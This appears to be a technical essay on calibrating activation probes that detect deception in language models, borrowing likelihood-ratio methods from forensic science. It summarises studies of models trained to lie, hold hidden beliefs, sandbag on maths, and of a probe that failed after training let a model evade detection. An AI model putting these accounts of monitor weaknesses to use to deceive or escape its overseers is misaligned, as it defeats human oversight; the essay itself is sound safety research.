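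The researchers then trained a new probe on data that included examples where the obedient answer was false. Its AUROC reached 0.98 when both answers followed the same character's instructions, though it might still fail in ways nobody has tested. On another model, Gemma 4, one of the earlier probes was nearly perfect on all three of the researchers' tests for misleading correlations, yet its AUROC was 0.17 when both answers followed the same character's instructions. Before a company claims that its probe detects falsehood, it should at least calibrate the probe on cases where the obedient answer is false.

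The UK's AI Security Institute studied whether detectors can reveal what a model believes. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines lying as making a false statement while believing it to be false. The definition doesn't require an intent to deceive. The researchers tested four detectors, two of them activation probes, on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When system prompts told the models to lie, all four tended to work better on the more capable models.

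Cooney and colleagues also trained 13 model organisms, which are models deliberately given a flaw for researchers to study. One acted on a hidden belief that the user was female. When asked for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, it used the feminine form of the verb, but when asked directly, it denied knowing the user's gender. To verify the beliefs, the researchers kept only responses in which the model's written reasoning showed the belief. They also checked that some of the organisms acted on their beliefs in unfamiliar tasks. The gender models did so 60% of the time when trained from one base model and 78% when trained from another.

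Detection was much worse on these organisms. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of honest cases correctly left unflagged, so guessing gets 0.5. The median for a widely used type of deception probe fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52. The researchers' own probe, which takes its reading as the model answers the question "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Both still had an AUROC of 0.75, so their scores kept some information, and a threshold set on more similar cases might have used it better. A language model that read the written reasoning did best, at 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

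Cooney and colleagues conclude that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about a model's beliefs, though they might still be useful as one of several auditing tools. A probe score can therefore justify opening an investigation, but a report that says "the model knew this was false" needs other evidence, such as the model giving the right answer to the same question elsewhere.

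Better test data will be hard to get. To label a statement as a lie, researchers must first establish what the model believes, which is itself a form of lie detection, so their test sets can contain only lies that some method can expose. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the field lacks examples that anyone can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Labels for intent would be even harder to get. Without them, a probe team cannot count how often a score occurs with and without an intent to deceive, and so has no basis for reporting a likelihood ratio for intent.

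Low scores can also mislead, because a model might do harm without representing it as wrong. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) trained two versions of a small model to be hostile on one narrow topic. One was simply hostile, while the other learned to justify its hostility as protecting the user. At the middle layers, a probe for harmful intent flagged 96% of cases from the simply hostile model, 21% from the self-justifying one and 33% from the original, harmless model. Relative to the harmless model, the likelihood ratio of an alarm was therefore about 2.9 for simple hostility and 0.64 for self-justifying hostility. Between the self-justifying and harmless models, an alarm was weak evidence for the harmless one.

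Haralambiev proposes that the self-justifying model had come to believe in its hostility, so the probe had no inner conflict to detect. The evidence for this is limited. Another of the paper's probes missed the model when it processed its own justifications but always caught it when it processed someone else's. The effect seems to depend on the exact words, and belief is only one possible reason. Haralambiev worked with models of 4 and 7 billion parameters, and the intent probe was already poor, flagging the harmless model 83% of the time at earlier layers. But the result still shows that a low score shouldn't count as evidence of safety against a kind of harm missing from the calibration set.

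Truth probes, which researchers train on plainly true and false statements, raise a similar problem when a model plays a role. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) scaled the probe readings so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures such as Darwin raised the readings for those figures' false beliefs by only 0.05. In a model with emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave widely, readings for falsehoods about historical atrocities rose by 0.28. The researchers took this to mean that role-play is shallow, but they warn that the probe may respond to how coherent or likely a statement is.

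Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, found that role-play did shift truth-probe readings. When models from four families played a European scholar living in 1500, they called between 41% and 89% of that period's falsehoods true, compared with 3% to 6% without the role, and the readings moved with the answers. Ghosh then removed the activation directions the probes used, which reduced the effect on the answers by at most 13%, so the models evidently reached most of their answers without relying on those directions.

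These two studies used different models and roles, and they don't settle how much a model's representation of truth depends on the character it is playing. But if the reading can shift with little relation to the answer, a report can't use it to claim that the model sincerely believed its statement. Deception probes may have the same weakness. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* found that the same trait is represented differently inside the model under different personas, and that this affects how well probes work.

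### Messages, conversations and tasks

The hypotheses also have to specify the unit being judged. "This message is deceptive" and "this conversation contains a deceptive message" are different claims with different likelihood ratios. The right unit depends on the work an alarm creates. If a reviewer has to read a whole conversation whenever the probe flags any message in it, false alarms should be counted per conversation. Gao calls the unit chosen this way the operational unit, and in one test used a task attempted ten times as the unit.

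Suppose a probe has a false-positive rate of p on single messages, and an honest conversation contains n messages. Each message has a probability of 1 − p of raising no alarm. If the messages are independent, the probability that none of them raises an alarm is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The probability of at least one false alarm is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a probe wrongly flags 5% of honest messages and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in an honest ten-message conversation is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40.1%. The chance is 22.6% for five messages and 64.2% for twenty. A false-positive rate that looks tolerable in a test on single messages could therefore send about two in five honest ten-message conversations to a reviewer.

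Messages in one conversation are rarely independent, because they share a topic, a user and often a system prompt. Without assuming independence, the most that anyone can say is

p ≤ probability of at least one false alarm ≤ np

with an upper limit of 1 if np is larger than that. For ten messages at 5%, the range is 5% to 50%. To see why, take 1,000 honest conversations of ten messages each. At 5%, the probe raises 500 false alarms among the 10,000 messages. If something in the system prompt triggers the probe, the alarms might come ten at a time and affect only 50 conversations. If no conversation ever has more than one, they affect 500.

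Testing the probe on more single messages won't narrow this range, because the rate per conversation depends on how the alarms cluster. The company has to run the probe on whole honest conversations and count how many raise an alarm. If it can't, it can still use the upper bound to choose a safe setting. A rate of 0.5% per message guarantees that at most 5% of honest ten-message conversations raise an alarm, however the alarms cluster.

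The choice of unit affects the likelihood ratio too. Suppose the probe flags 80% of deceptive messages and 5% of honest ones, so that an alarm on a message has a likelihood ratio of 16. If alarms on different messages are independent, a ten-message conversation with one deceptive message has a 1 − 0.2 × 0.95⁹, or 87%, chance of at least one alarm, compared with 40% for an entirely honest conversation of the same length. At least one alarm in a conversation therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 2.2. The ratio is lower because the probe has many chances to raise a false alarm in a long honest conversation.

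The base rate has to use the same unit as the likelihood ratio. If 1 transcript in 2,000 is deceptive, and each deceptive transcript has one deceptive message out of ten, then only 1 message in 20,000 is deceptive. Someone who multiplies a message's likelihood ratio by the prior odds for transcripts will overstate the posterior odds about tenfold.

Mismatched units have affected published results. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that their deception probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-positive rate. Cooney and colleagues tried to reproduce this and found that the released code set the threshold from individual token scores, although the probe judged each response by its average score. With a threshold set on whole responses, the detection rate fell to 73.2%.

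## Gathering calibration data that match the cases in use

The company's likelihood ratio of 30 applies to a new transcript only if deceptive and honest transcripts in use get scores similar to those of their counterparts in the calibration set. Forensic scientists have the same problem when they test a method on one collection of recordings and then apply it to a recording from a new case.

### The relevant population and the conditions of the case

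Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues (2021), in *Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison*, require calibration recordings to represent the relevant population, meaning the people who might have been speaking if the suspect wasn't. The recordings must also reflect the conditions of the case, such as background noise, compression and length. Morrison and Enzinger explain in *Introduction to forensic voice comparison* (2019) that a mismatch in conditions between two recordings can hide a difference between speakers or look like one.

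For a probe, the relevant population is the honest transcripts that could have reached the reviewer in place of a deceptive one. The conditions to match include the model version, language, context length, system prompt and available tools. Any of these can change the activations, and so the score, without making the model more or less honest.

Calibration data should also match the kind of user. The probe that Kramár and colleagues chose for most of their experiments caught 91% of short requests for help with cyberattacks. It wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts, but 6.7% of legitimate questions about security, such as how a past breach worked. An alarm therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 130 against ordinary coding prompts, but only about 14 against legitimate security questions. An operator whose customers are security firms should use the second figure.

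Earlier filtering also changes the population. *Database selection for forensic voice comparison* argues that investigators submit two recordings for analysis only if the voices already sound alike. The right comparison is therefore with speakers who sound similar enough to have been submitted, not with the general public.

Suppose the company adds a first filter that removes every transcript in which the model answered correctly and lets through all the lies, honest mistakes and stories. Of the 1,000 honest transcripts in the calibration set, 100 remain, and 4 of those score between 0.8 and 0.9. The likelihood ratio for that range drops from 30 to 15% / 4%, or 3.75. The filter also raises the prior odds of deception in ordinary traffic from 1 in 1,999 to about 1 in 200, so a transcript in that range has about a 1.8% chance of being deceptive. Combining the new prior odds with the old ratio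 of 30 would count the filter's effect twice and give 13%.

Only testing shows which conditions matter for a given probe. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) found that probes trained in one of four languages were about as accurate in the others, at least on synthetic text. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) found that one formatting choice, leaving the model's earlier reasoning in the context, lowered probe AUROC by 0.13 to 0.17 on a small model but changed it by less than 0.02 on the largest model in the same family.

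There is no precise rule for how closely calibration data must match the cases in use. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026) points out that matching more features of a case can leave an analyst with too little data. According to *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations of Forensic Expert Opinions* (2024), how well a test represents a case is a personal judgement. *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017) says that two decision-makers can have different relevant populations in mind, and so need different likelihood ratios.

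Morrison and colleagues accept that the judgement is subjective. They recommend making it only in the earliest steps of the work, where bias has less influence on the conclusion, and describing the data in enough detail that another expert could disagree. A probe team can do this by choosing the calibration set before it sees the score in question and reporting separate counts for each kind of honest transcript.

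### Which changes a likelihood ratio survives

If only the base rate changes, the likelihood ratio stays at 30 and the scores don't need recalibrating. For example, if deception became ten times as common, at 1 transcript in 200, the chance of deception at this score would rise from 1.5% to 13%.

The ratio is no longer valid if the distribution of scores changes within either group. Suppose deception became ten times as common because a new search tool led the model to invent results, and only 3% of these new lies score in the band. Nine in ten lies would then be new, so the share of lies in the band would fall from 15% to 0.1 × 15% + 0.9 × 3%, or 4.2%. The ratio would be 8.4 and the chance of deception about 4%, not 13%. A large change in the base rate usually has a cause, and the company should find out whether the same cause changed the scores. Deliberate evasion also makes the calibration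 data less representative, because someone trying to beat the probe will produce positives that don't score like the old ones.

A ratio can fail badly when input length changes. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts and set the thresholds on short prompts too. They then built very long prompts by surrounding short requests with whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

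The table compares three of the paper's designs. The attention probe takes a weighted average over all tokens, with weights that depend on the activations. MultiMax has 20 sets of weights and adds up the highest token score from each set. The rolling probe takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest. The likelihood ratios follow from the paper's error rates.

| Probe | Input | Attacks flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Likelihood ratio of an alarm |
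|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Short | 90% | 0.3% | 300 |
| Attention | Long | 12% | 0.0% | Too few false alarms to measure |
| MultiMax | Short | 90% | 1.1% | 81 |
| MultiMax | Long | 100% | 82% | 1.2 |
| Rolling | Short | 91% | 0.7% | 130 |
| Rolling | Long | 97% | 1.2% | 79 |

The attention probe missed 88% of the long attacks, probably because so much harmless code diluted the signal. Among short prompts, a harmless one is ten times as likely as an attack to raise no alarm, so the absence of an alarm is good evidence of harmlessness. Among long prompts, a harmless one is only 1.1 times as likely to raise none. MultiMax, by contrast, flagged most of the harmless long prompts, because any of their hundreds of thousands of tokens could score high enough to raise an alarm.

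Calibrating MultiMax on long prompts would give the correct ratio of 1.2, but an alarm would still be almost worthless as evidence. Fixing the probe takes a better design or better training data. An attention probe trained on long prompts missed 1.3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts, but training cost 22 times as much. Even the rolling probe, which worked well on long prompts, needs a separate ratio for them.

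### Keeping related transcripts together

A probe team needs separate data for training the probe, calibrating its scores and testing the result. If the team assigns transcripts to these sets at random, near-copies will end up in more than one set. Ten conversations built from the same prompt share a topic and much of their wording, so a probe trained on nine of them will do better on the tenth than on conversations built from new prompts.

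In voice comparison, Morrison and colleagues recommend testing a system only on speakers whose recordings were not used to train or calibrate it, because reusing speakers would make the results too optimistic. For transcripts, the equivalent of a shared speaker is a shared source prompt, user account, task template or anything else that makes them alike. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept all transcripts built from the same source prompt together in either the training set or the validation set. Kramár and colleagues went further by taking their ordinary traffic for training from one Google product and for testing from another, which also tests whether the probe works in a new setting.

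If the company has too few transcripts for separate calibration and test sets, it can use cross-validation. It sets aside all the transcripts from one account, calibrates on the rest, applies that calibration to the account it set aside, and repeats this for each account. It then calibrates on all the transcripts for actual use.

Grouping also affects how much evidence the counts provide. If the company's 200 deceptive transcripts came from running 20 scenarios ten times each, the 30 in the band might come from only three or four scenarios. The 200 transcripts would then provide about as much evidence as a number of independent examples closer to 20 than to 200.

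### Substitutes for real positives

The company would have to read about 400,000 ordinary transcripts to find 200 real lies. Reading only the high-scoring ones would be quicker, but it would leave out every lie the probe missed and make the share of lies in the band look much larger than 15%. A fairer method is to read random samples from every score range and weight them. If the company reads 1 in 100 of the low-scoring transcripts, each lie it finds there counts as 100, though it may still find very few.

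Most developers therefore produce positives on purpose. The easiest way is to tell a model to lie, but the role-play tests by von Klinski and colleagues suggested that a probe may respond to the instruction instead of the lie. The team thinks the probes it tested differed mainly in their training examples. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) also stress the choice of paired instructions that tell a model to be honest or to lie, in *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*. If the calibration set contains the same instructions as the training set, calibration won't reveal that the probe is responding to them, and the ratio will be too high for lies that nobody asked for.

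The negatives must also resemble the cases in use. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al.) set its threshold to give a 1% false-alarm rate on chat unrelated to deception. Apollo Research says the probe fires far less on such chat, and so may partly detect text about deception. If so, honest conversations about fraud would raise false alarms more than 1% of the time.

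Synthetic transcripts are another substitute. People or other models write them, and the monitored model only reads them. They cost little to produce, and a team can reuse them for every new model. Hollinsworth and colleagues assembled 163,016 transcripts. They made about three quarters of these by taking an existing example and adding a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false reply. If the lies are scripted and the honest answers are the model's own, a probe can learn to detect scripting rather than lying, so the researchers added scripted examples to the groups of transcripts that models had generated themselves. They describe the collection as largely artificial, and only 5.5% of it includes a model's reasoning.

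A third approach is to train a model to misbehave, so that it lies without any instruction in the prompt, but the training itself may leave traces in the activations. *When LLMs Learn to Be Consistently Wrong* describes five models, each trained in an honest and a deceptive version. In four of the models, probes told the two versions apart almost perfectly within the first three layers, but the probes may have learned to recognise which version was running rather than whether it was lying.

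Results also vary greatly between trained models. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it, including seven from Cooney and colleagues' study of models with verified beliefs. At thresholds that allowed at most 2% false alarms, the probes caught 94% of one model's lies and 5% of another's. If the false alarm rate were exactly 2%, an alarm would have a likelihood ratio of 47 for the first model and 2.5 for the second.

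The second model had learned to do badly at maths on purpose. When the researchers included an example of this earlier in the conversation, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. They suspect that without the example, the model may not have believed it had the hidden goal. If so, some of the denials labelled as lies weren't lies.

Calibration on synthetic data can still carry over to other cases. Hollinsworth and colleagues set thresholds that flagged 5% of honest synthetic transcripts, then applied them to models that had changed an answer because of a hint without mentioning it. On the larger models, their most elaborate probe caught 53% to 97% of the deceptive answers and flagged 0% to 7% of the honest ones. On the smallest model in each of two families, the two more elaborate designs flagged 20% to 97% of honest answers. When a probe flags 97% of honest answers, the likelihood ratio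 of an alarm can't exceed 1.03. The pattern was similar when Chinese models answered politically sensitive questions.

The same study reports how much sabotage by AI agents the probes catch at a 1% false-positive rate. The researchers set the threshold on the test cases, so those figures don't show whether a threshold set on one group of cases would give a similar false-positive rate on another.

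Anthropic describes earlier results on synthetic data and trained-in deception as discouraging, and cites a benchmark in which detectors failed to generalise across types of lie. The company should therefore calculate a separate ratio for each source of positives. If prompted lies give a ratio of 30 and trained-in lies give 5, a pooled ratio would depend mostly on how many of each the company happened to make. Reporting both ratios is more honest, and any real lies the company finds can help show which is closer to the ratio for real lies.

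### What wrong labels do to the ratio

Suppose the company's readers missed 20 lies among the 1,000 transcripts they labeled honest. If these lies score like the others, 15% of them, or 3, fall in the band, so only 2 of the 5 transcripts labeled honest in the band are actually honest. With correct labels, 33 of 220 deceptive transcripts (15%) and 2 of 980 honest ones (0.2%) would fall in the band, for a ratio of about 74. Mislabeling 2% of the transcripts in the honest set reduces that ratio to 30.

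In general, let p be the true share of positives with a given score, q the true share of negatives, and e the fraction of supposed negatives that are really positive. Then

measured likelihood ratio = p / ((1 − e) × q + e × p)

If a fraction e of the examples labelled negative are really positive, and the probe scores them like other positives, the measured likelihood ratio can't exceed 1/e, however good the probe is. If 2% of the negatives are mislabelled, the limit is 50. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of their labels are wrong, and if that rate applies to their negatives, the limit is about 135.

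Errors among the positives matter less for high scores. If 10% of the company's positives were really honest, a true ratio of 30 would be estimated as about 27.

The formula also shows that the company can use ordinary traffic as negatives without reading it, so it has plenty of real negatives even though real positives are scarce. If 1 transcript in 2,000 is deceptive, e is 0.05%, and a true ratio of 30 would be measured as 29.6.

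These calculations assume that labeling errors are independent of the score. If the readers saw the scores and, as a result, labeled three of the five honest transcripts in the band as deceptive, the ratio would rise from 30 to 81. The people who label calibration data should not see the probe's output.

Some properties are hard to label even with care. McKenzie and colleagues built probes to detect high-stakes interactions, in which a model's output could lead to serious harm. They trained the probes on synthetic text and tested them on six other data sets. GPT-4o labeled all the data, and pairs of researchers rated small samples from each data set to check the labels.

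| Data set | Contents | Average tokens | Two people agree | A person and GPT-4o agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Chats with harmful requests | 276 | 80% | 89% |
| MT Samples | Medical reports | 785 | 85% | 93% |
| MTS Dialog | Doctor–patient conversations | 328 | 78% | 84% |
| ToolACE | Synthetic tool use | 804 | 79% | 87% |
| Aya Redteaming | Prompts meant to elicit harm | 23 | 58% | 75% |
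| Mental Health | Social media posts | 170 | 85% | 92% |

The 58% for Aya Redteaming could be off by 21 percentage points because the samples were so small. Still, if two careful people often disagree about what counts as high stakes, a ratio can only measure agreement with a particular labeller, in this case GPT-4o.

The researchers also plotted the probes' scores against the share of high-stakes cases at each score. The curves differed between data sets, but most lay above the line of perfect calibration, so the scores were generally too low relative to GPT-4o's labels. Calibration was particularly poor on MTS Dialog and Mental Health. MTS Dialog had only 86 test cases, so its curve may be mostly noise. On Mental Health, people agreed with GPT-4o 92% of the time, so bad labels are unlikely to be the main cause. The probes gave false alarms on very short Mental Health posts such as "What's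 the schedule?". On ToolACE, they often missed high-stakes cases, because a routine request for a stock price can matter a lot when the model serves a trading firm.

A single curve for all six data sets would have hidden these differences. Even the separate curves probably make the probes look better than they are, because the researchers removed cases that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous and made half of each test set high-stakes. Real traffic includes ambiguous cases, and high-stakes cases rarely make up half of it.

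Retraining with just 32 added examples from the target data set improved the probes' AUROC. But retraining also changes the scores, so the team then needs to recalibrate them on examples it did not use for retraining.

### Rechecking and withdrawing a calibration

A calibration can stop working without any visible fault in the probe. *The Probe Went Silent*, a blog post by the pseudonymous bigsnarfdude (2026), describes an experiment in which FAR.AI researchers trained a model on a coding task without penalizing it for being caught by a detector. The AUROC of their deception probes fell from 0.991 to 0.376, so honest examples tended to outscore deceptive ones. An ordinary model update could have a similar effect.

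Morrison and colleagues let an expert reuse an old validation if its population and conditions are similar enough to the new case. Otherwise the expert should run a new validation, or stop the evaluation if suitable data aren't available. The company could apply the same rule.

1. Record what the calibration covers: the versions of the model and probe, the pooling method, the system prompts, languages, input lengths and tools, and where the positives and negatives came from.

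2. Every month, count how many of 20,000 randomly chosen transcripts score in the band, with no more than one from each account. If nothing has changed, about 100 should. The original 0.5% rests on only five transcripts, so the first of these counts will also give a better baseline. Repeat the count separately for long inputs and any other group with its own ratio.

3. If the count changes by more than chance would explain, read a random 20 of the transcripts in the band. A doubling from 100 to 200 could mean that honest transcripts now score higher, which halves the ratio, or that there are about 100 more lies. In the second case, around half of the 20 would be deceptive.

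4. Every few months, make new positives with the current model and add any real ones found since the last check. The monthly count can't reveal a fall in the scores of deceptive transcripts, because there are too few of them in ordinary traffic.

5. Withdraw the likelihood ratio as soon as the model's weights or the probe change, and recalibrate on both positives and negatives from the new version. After a smaller change, such as a new tool or system prompt, withdraw it for the affected transcripts until a check shows that it still holds. In the meantime, reviewers can use the raw score to decide what to read first, if a quick test shows that it still ranks known lies above honest transcripts, but they should not see the old ratio beside it.

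## Turning a score into a likelihood ratio

Once the company has a calibration set, it can convert scores into likelihood ratios. Every method compares how often positives and negatives get scores like the one being converted. The methods differ mainly in how they treat scores that few calibration transcripts received.

### Counting in bands

The company's ratio of 30 came from the simplest method, which is to divide the scores into bands and count the transcripts in each. Suppose these are the counts for the whole calibration set:

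| Score | Deceptive (of 200) | Honest (of 1,000) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 20 | 800 | 0.125 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 20 | 120 | 0.83 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 25 | 50 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 45 | 23 | 9.8 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 30 | 5 | 30 |
| 0.9 to 0.95 | 30 | 2 | 75 |
| 0.95 to 1 | 30 | 0 | Infinite |

A ratio below 1 is evidence of honesty. A score under 0.2, for example, is eight times as probable if the transcript is honest.

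Counting treats every score in a band as equally strong evidence, so the ratio jumps at the edges. A score of 0.899 gets a ratio of 30, and a score of 0.901 gets 75. Narrower bands have smaller jumps but contain fewer transcripts, so a single transcript can change their ratios a lot. If the company split the 0.8 to 0.9 band in half, it might find 13 deceptive and 4 honest transcripts in the lower half, and 17 and 1 in the upper half. The ratios would be 16 and 85. If one of the honest transcripts in the lower half had scored high enough to fall in the upper half, the ratios would be 22 and 43.

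In the top band, counting fails completely. The company found no honest transcripts there, so the formula divides by zero.

Counting is a good choice when every band holds at least a few dozen transcripts of each kind. Anyone can check the result, and the method assumes nothing about how the scores are distributed. The company should choose the band edges before it looks at the score in question, because moving an edge can change the ratio a lot. A team that uses another method should still compare its results with the counts.

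### Density estimates

Instead of counting, the company can draw one smooth curve for the scores of deceptive transcripts and another for those of honest ones. A curve's height at a given score shows how densely the transcripts' scores cluster there, and the likelihood ratio is the first curve's height at that score divided by the second's. This works better on z, the probe's output before the sigmoid, because the sigmoid squeezes the strongest scores together just below 1.

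The simplest curves are two normal distributions, which need only a mean and a variance for each group, but real scores often don't have this shape. If the two curves have different widths, the wider one is higher at both extremes, so a very high score can count as evidence for the wrong hypothesis. *Calculation of Forensic Likelihood Ratios* (Morrison, 2015) shows this problem in a simulation where the ratio rose with the score until just past the average positive score, then fell.

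A kernel density estimate makes no assumption about the overall shape of the score distribution. It puts a small bell curve on each calibration score and averages the curves. Morrison chose the width of these curves, called the bandwidth, by eye and set it to 0.2. At 0.02, the ratio fluctuated erratically with small changes in the score, and at 2 it stayed close to 1 across a broad range of scores.

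The choice of bandwidth matters most where data are sparse. Suppose the company's highest-scoring honest transcript has z = 2.6, and a new transcript has z = 3.6, or a score of 0.97. The estimated density of honest transcripts at 3.6 then comes almost entirely from the tails of the curves centered on the one or two highest-scoring honest transcripts. Widening the bandwidth from 0.3 to 0.5 would raise that density more than twentyfold and reduce the likelihood ratio by about the same factor.

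Kernel density estimates suit large calibration sets whose scores are unusually distributed, as when honest transcripts form one cluster of factual answers and another of stories. The company should use them only in score ranges where it has plenty of data, and check that the likelihood ratio never falls as the score rises.

### Logistic regression and the calibration set's prior odds

Logistic regression is popular in forensic voice comparison, according to Morrison's *Tutorial on logistic-regression calibration and fusion* (2013). It assumes that the log-odds of a transcript being positive follow a straight line:

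log-odds of deception = a + b × z

The fitting procedure finds the a and b that make the calibration labels most probable. Fitting the line to the counts above, using each band's midpoint for all its scores, gives a = −0.61 and b = 1.41. A score of 0.85 has z = 1.73, so the fitted log-odds are −0.61 + 1.41 × 1.73 = 1.83, or odds of 6.2 to 1. This is a probability of 86%.

These are posterior odds for the calibration set, with its 200 deceptive transcripts and 1,000 honest ones. In logarithms, Bayes' rule says that the posterior log-odds equal the prior log-odds plus the log of the likelihood ratio. The company therefore has to subtract the calibration set's prior log-odds:

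ln LR = (a + b × z) − ln(200 / 1,000)

ln LR = −0.61 + 1.41 × z + 1.61

ln LR = 1.00 + 1.41 × z

For a score of 0.85, the log-likelihood ratio is 1.83 + 1.61 = 3.44, so the likelihood ratio is e^3.44, or about 31. Adding the prior log-odds for ordinary traffic, ln(1 / 1,999) = −7.60, gives posterior log-odds of −4.16, or a 1.5% chance of deception, as before.

A company that forgot the subtraction would report a ratio of about 6, a fifth of the correct value. With 1,000 deceptive transcripts and 200 honest ones, the same mistake would produce a ratio five times the correct value.

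The counts come from the data used to fit the line, not from the probe's own training data. Some software can give the two groups equal total weight, for example by counting each of the 200 deceptive transcripts five times. The prior odds are then 1 to 1 and their logarithm is zero, so there is nothing to subtract. Subtracting −1.61 anyway would make the likelihood ratio five times too high.

McCarthy, van Zandwijk and colleagues made the same correction in *Forensic Activity Classification Using Digital Traces from iPhones* (2025). They trained a classifier on phone data to distinguish activities such as driving and running, then fitted a logistic curve to its scores. To get a likelihood ratio, they divided the posterior odds by the ratio of the two activities' counts in the training set. In their tests, the method produced useful ratios for 167 of 171 pairs of activities.

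They fitted the logistic curve to scores from the same data that had trained the classifier, which is risky to copy because it can make the evidence look too strong. Ypma, Maaskant-van Wijk and colleagues (2020), in *Calculating LRs for presence of body fluids from mRNA assay data*, avoided this by splitting their samples into 40% for training, 40% for calibration and 20% for testing.

Logistic regression gives steady results with modest amounts of data because it estimates only two numbers. If b is positive, the likelihood ratio always rises with the score, without jumps between bands. Within the company's 0.8 to 0.9 band, the ratio rises from about 19 to 60.

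The weakness is that the line continues where there are no data. At a score of 0.99, the company's line gives a ratio of about 1,800, although no honest transcript scored above 0.95. The method also fails if every positive scores above every negative. Morrison and Poh explain in *Avoiding overstating the strength of forensic evidence* that the best-fitting slope is then infinite, so the result depends on when the software stops searching.

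A straight line can also be the wrong shape. *Bi-Gaussianized calibration* warns that results from logistic regression "may be far from perfectly calibrated", and proposes a method that maps the scores towards the distribution that perfectly calibrated ratios should follow. The method calibrated better than logistic regression on both synthetic and real data. Still, logistic regression is a sensible default for a set the size of the company's, as long as the line agrees with the counts in the bands.

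### Isotonic regression by pooling

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score is never weaker evidence than a lower one, so the relationship between score and evidence need not be linear. The standard way to fit it is the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm (PAV).

The company sorts its transcripts by score and gives each deceptive one the value 1 and each honest one the value 0. Wherever a value is lower than the one before it, PAV replaces both with their average, and it keeps merging neighbours until the values no longer fall. Suppose seven neighbouring transcripts have the values 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0. The last two are out of order, so both become 0.5. This is still lower than the 1 before it, so the last three become 0.67, and the merging continues until all seven have the value 6/7.

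This value is a posterior probability in the calibration set, so it needs the same correction as the logistic line. A probability of 6/7 means odds of 6 to 1. Dividing by the prior odds of 1 to 5 gives a likelihood ratio of 30. The method is equivalent to counting in bands, except that the algorithm sets the band edges.

PAV's results are least reliable at the extremes. Every deceptive transcript that scores above the highest honest one gets a probability of 1 and an infinite ratio. In the company's set, this happens to at least the 30 deceptive transcripts that score above 0.95. Between the extremes, the ratio can stay flat across a wide range of scores and then jump. Morrison advises caution for these reasons, and notes that two other forensic researchers, Ramos and González-Rodríguez, use PAV to measure a system's performance but don't propose it for calculating ratios in casework.

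Morrison also describes a 2014 simulation by Ali with only 20 positive scores and 1,000 negative ones. Logistic regression was more accurate than PAV or kernel density estimates, even when the score distributions didn't suit a straight-line fit. Ali preferred PAV because its results varied less from sample to sample. Morrison disagreed because, at some scores, logistic regression's worst result was better than PAV's best.

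PAV is a good choice when a team has thousands of transcripts of each kind and doubts that a straight line fits. With fewer transcripts, it is more useful as a check on the logistic line. If the PAV steps drift steadily away from that line, the line is probably the wrong shape.

The assumption that higher scores are stronger evidence also needs checking. If a logging bug gave random transcripts the maximum score, that score would be weaker evidence than the scores just below it. PAV would hide this problem by merging the two groups, but counting transcripts in narrow score bands would reveal it.

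### What a single score leaves out

All these methods calculate how strong the score is as evidence, which can differ from how strong the activations are as evidence. Morrison simulated a population with known true likelihood ratios to see how much this matters.

Each of the 1,000 simulated sources, which could stand for speakers or panes of glass, produced measurements that varied around its own average. Morrison compared a range of simulated crime-scene measurements with two suspects, whose averages were 0 and 2. He then drew 100 sample sets, used several methods to calculate likelihood ratios from each, and compared the results with the true values. The errors below are medians across the sample sets, converted from logarithms to factors. A factor of 1.33 means a ratio was typically a third too high or a quarter too low.

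| Method | Typical error factor |
|---|---|
| Model the measurements directly, without a score | 1.12 |
| Score, then PAV | 1.18 |
| Score, then kernel density | 1.22 |
| Score, then logistic regression | 1.33 |
| Score, then two bell curves of equal width | 1.9 |
| Score, then two bell curves of different widths | 3.6 |
| Score that measures only difference | 1.6 |

Most of these methods used a score that reflected both how similar two measurements were and how typical the crime-scene measurement was of the population. The last one used only the difference between the two measurements, so it ignored typicality. For the suspect with an average of 2, crime-scene measurements of 0 and 4 are equally far away, but 0 is common in the population and 4 is rare. The true likelihood ratios are therefore about 0.3, which is evidence against the suspect being the source, and about 1.5, which is evidence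 for it. A score based only on the difference gives both measurements the same ratio.

This is a helpful test, but it doesn't settle which method a probe team should use. Morrison trained the conversions on 3,000 positive and 148,500 negative scores, far more than the company has, and PAV benefits from large samples. Also, all the true ratios were between about 0.3 and 4, so the simulation can't show which method works best when the evidence is strong.

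A probe trained on both deceptive and honest examples has an advantage over a difference-only score because it takes both groups into account. A score that measured only how closely a transcript resembled the average deceptive one would be more like Morrison's worst case. But even a good probe discards information, which may include evidence in the activations that the user asked for a story. That evidence matters because the company's ratio was only about 2 when the alternative to deception was that the model was writing lines for a character.

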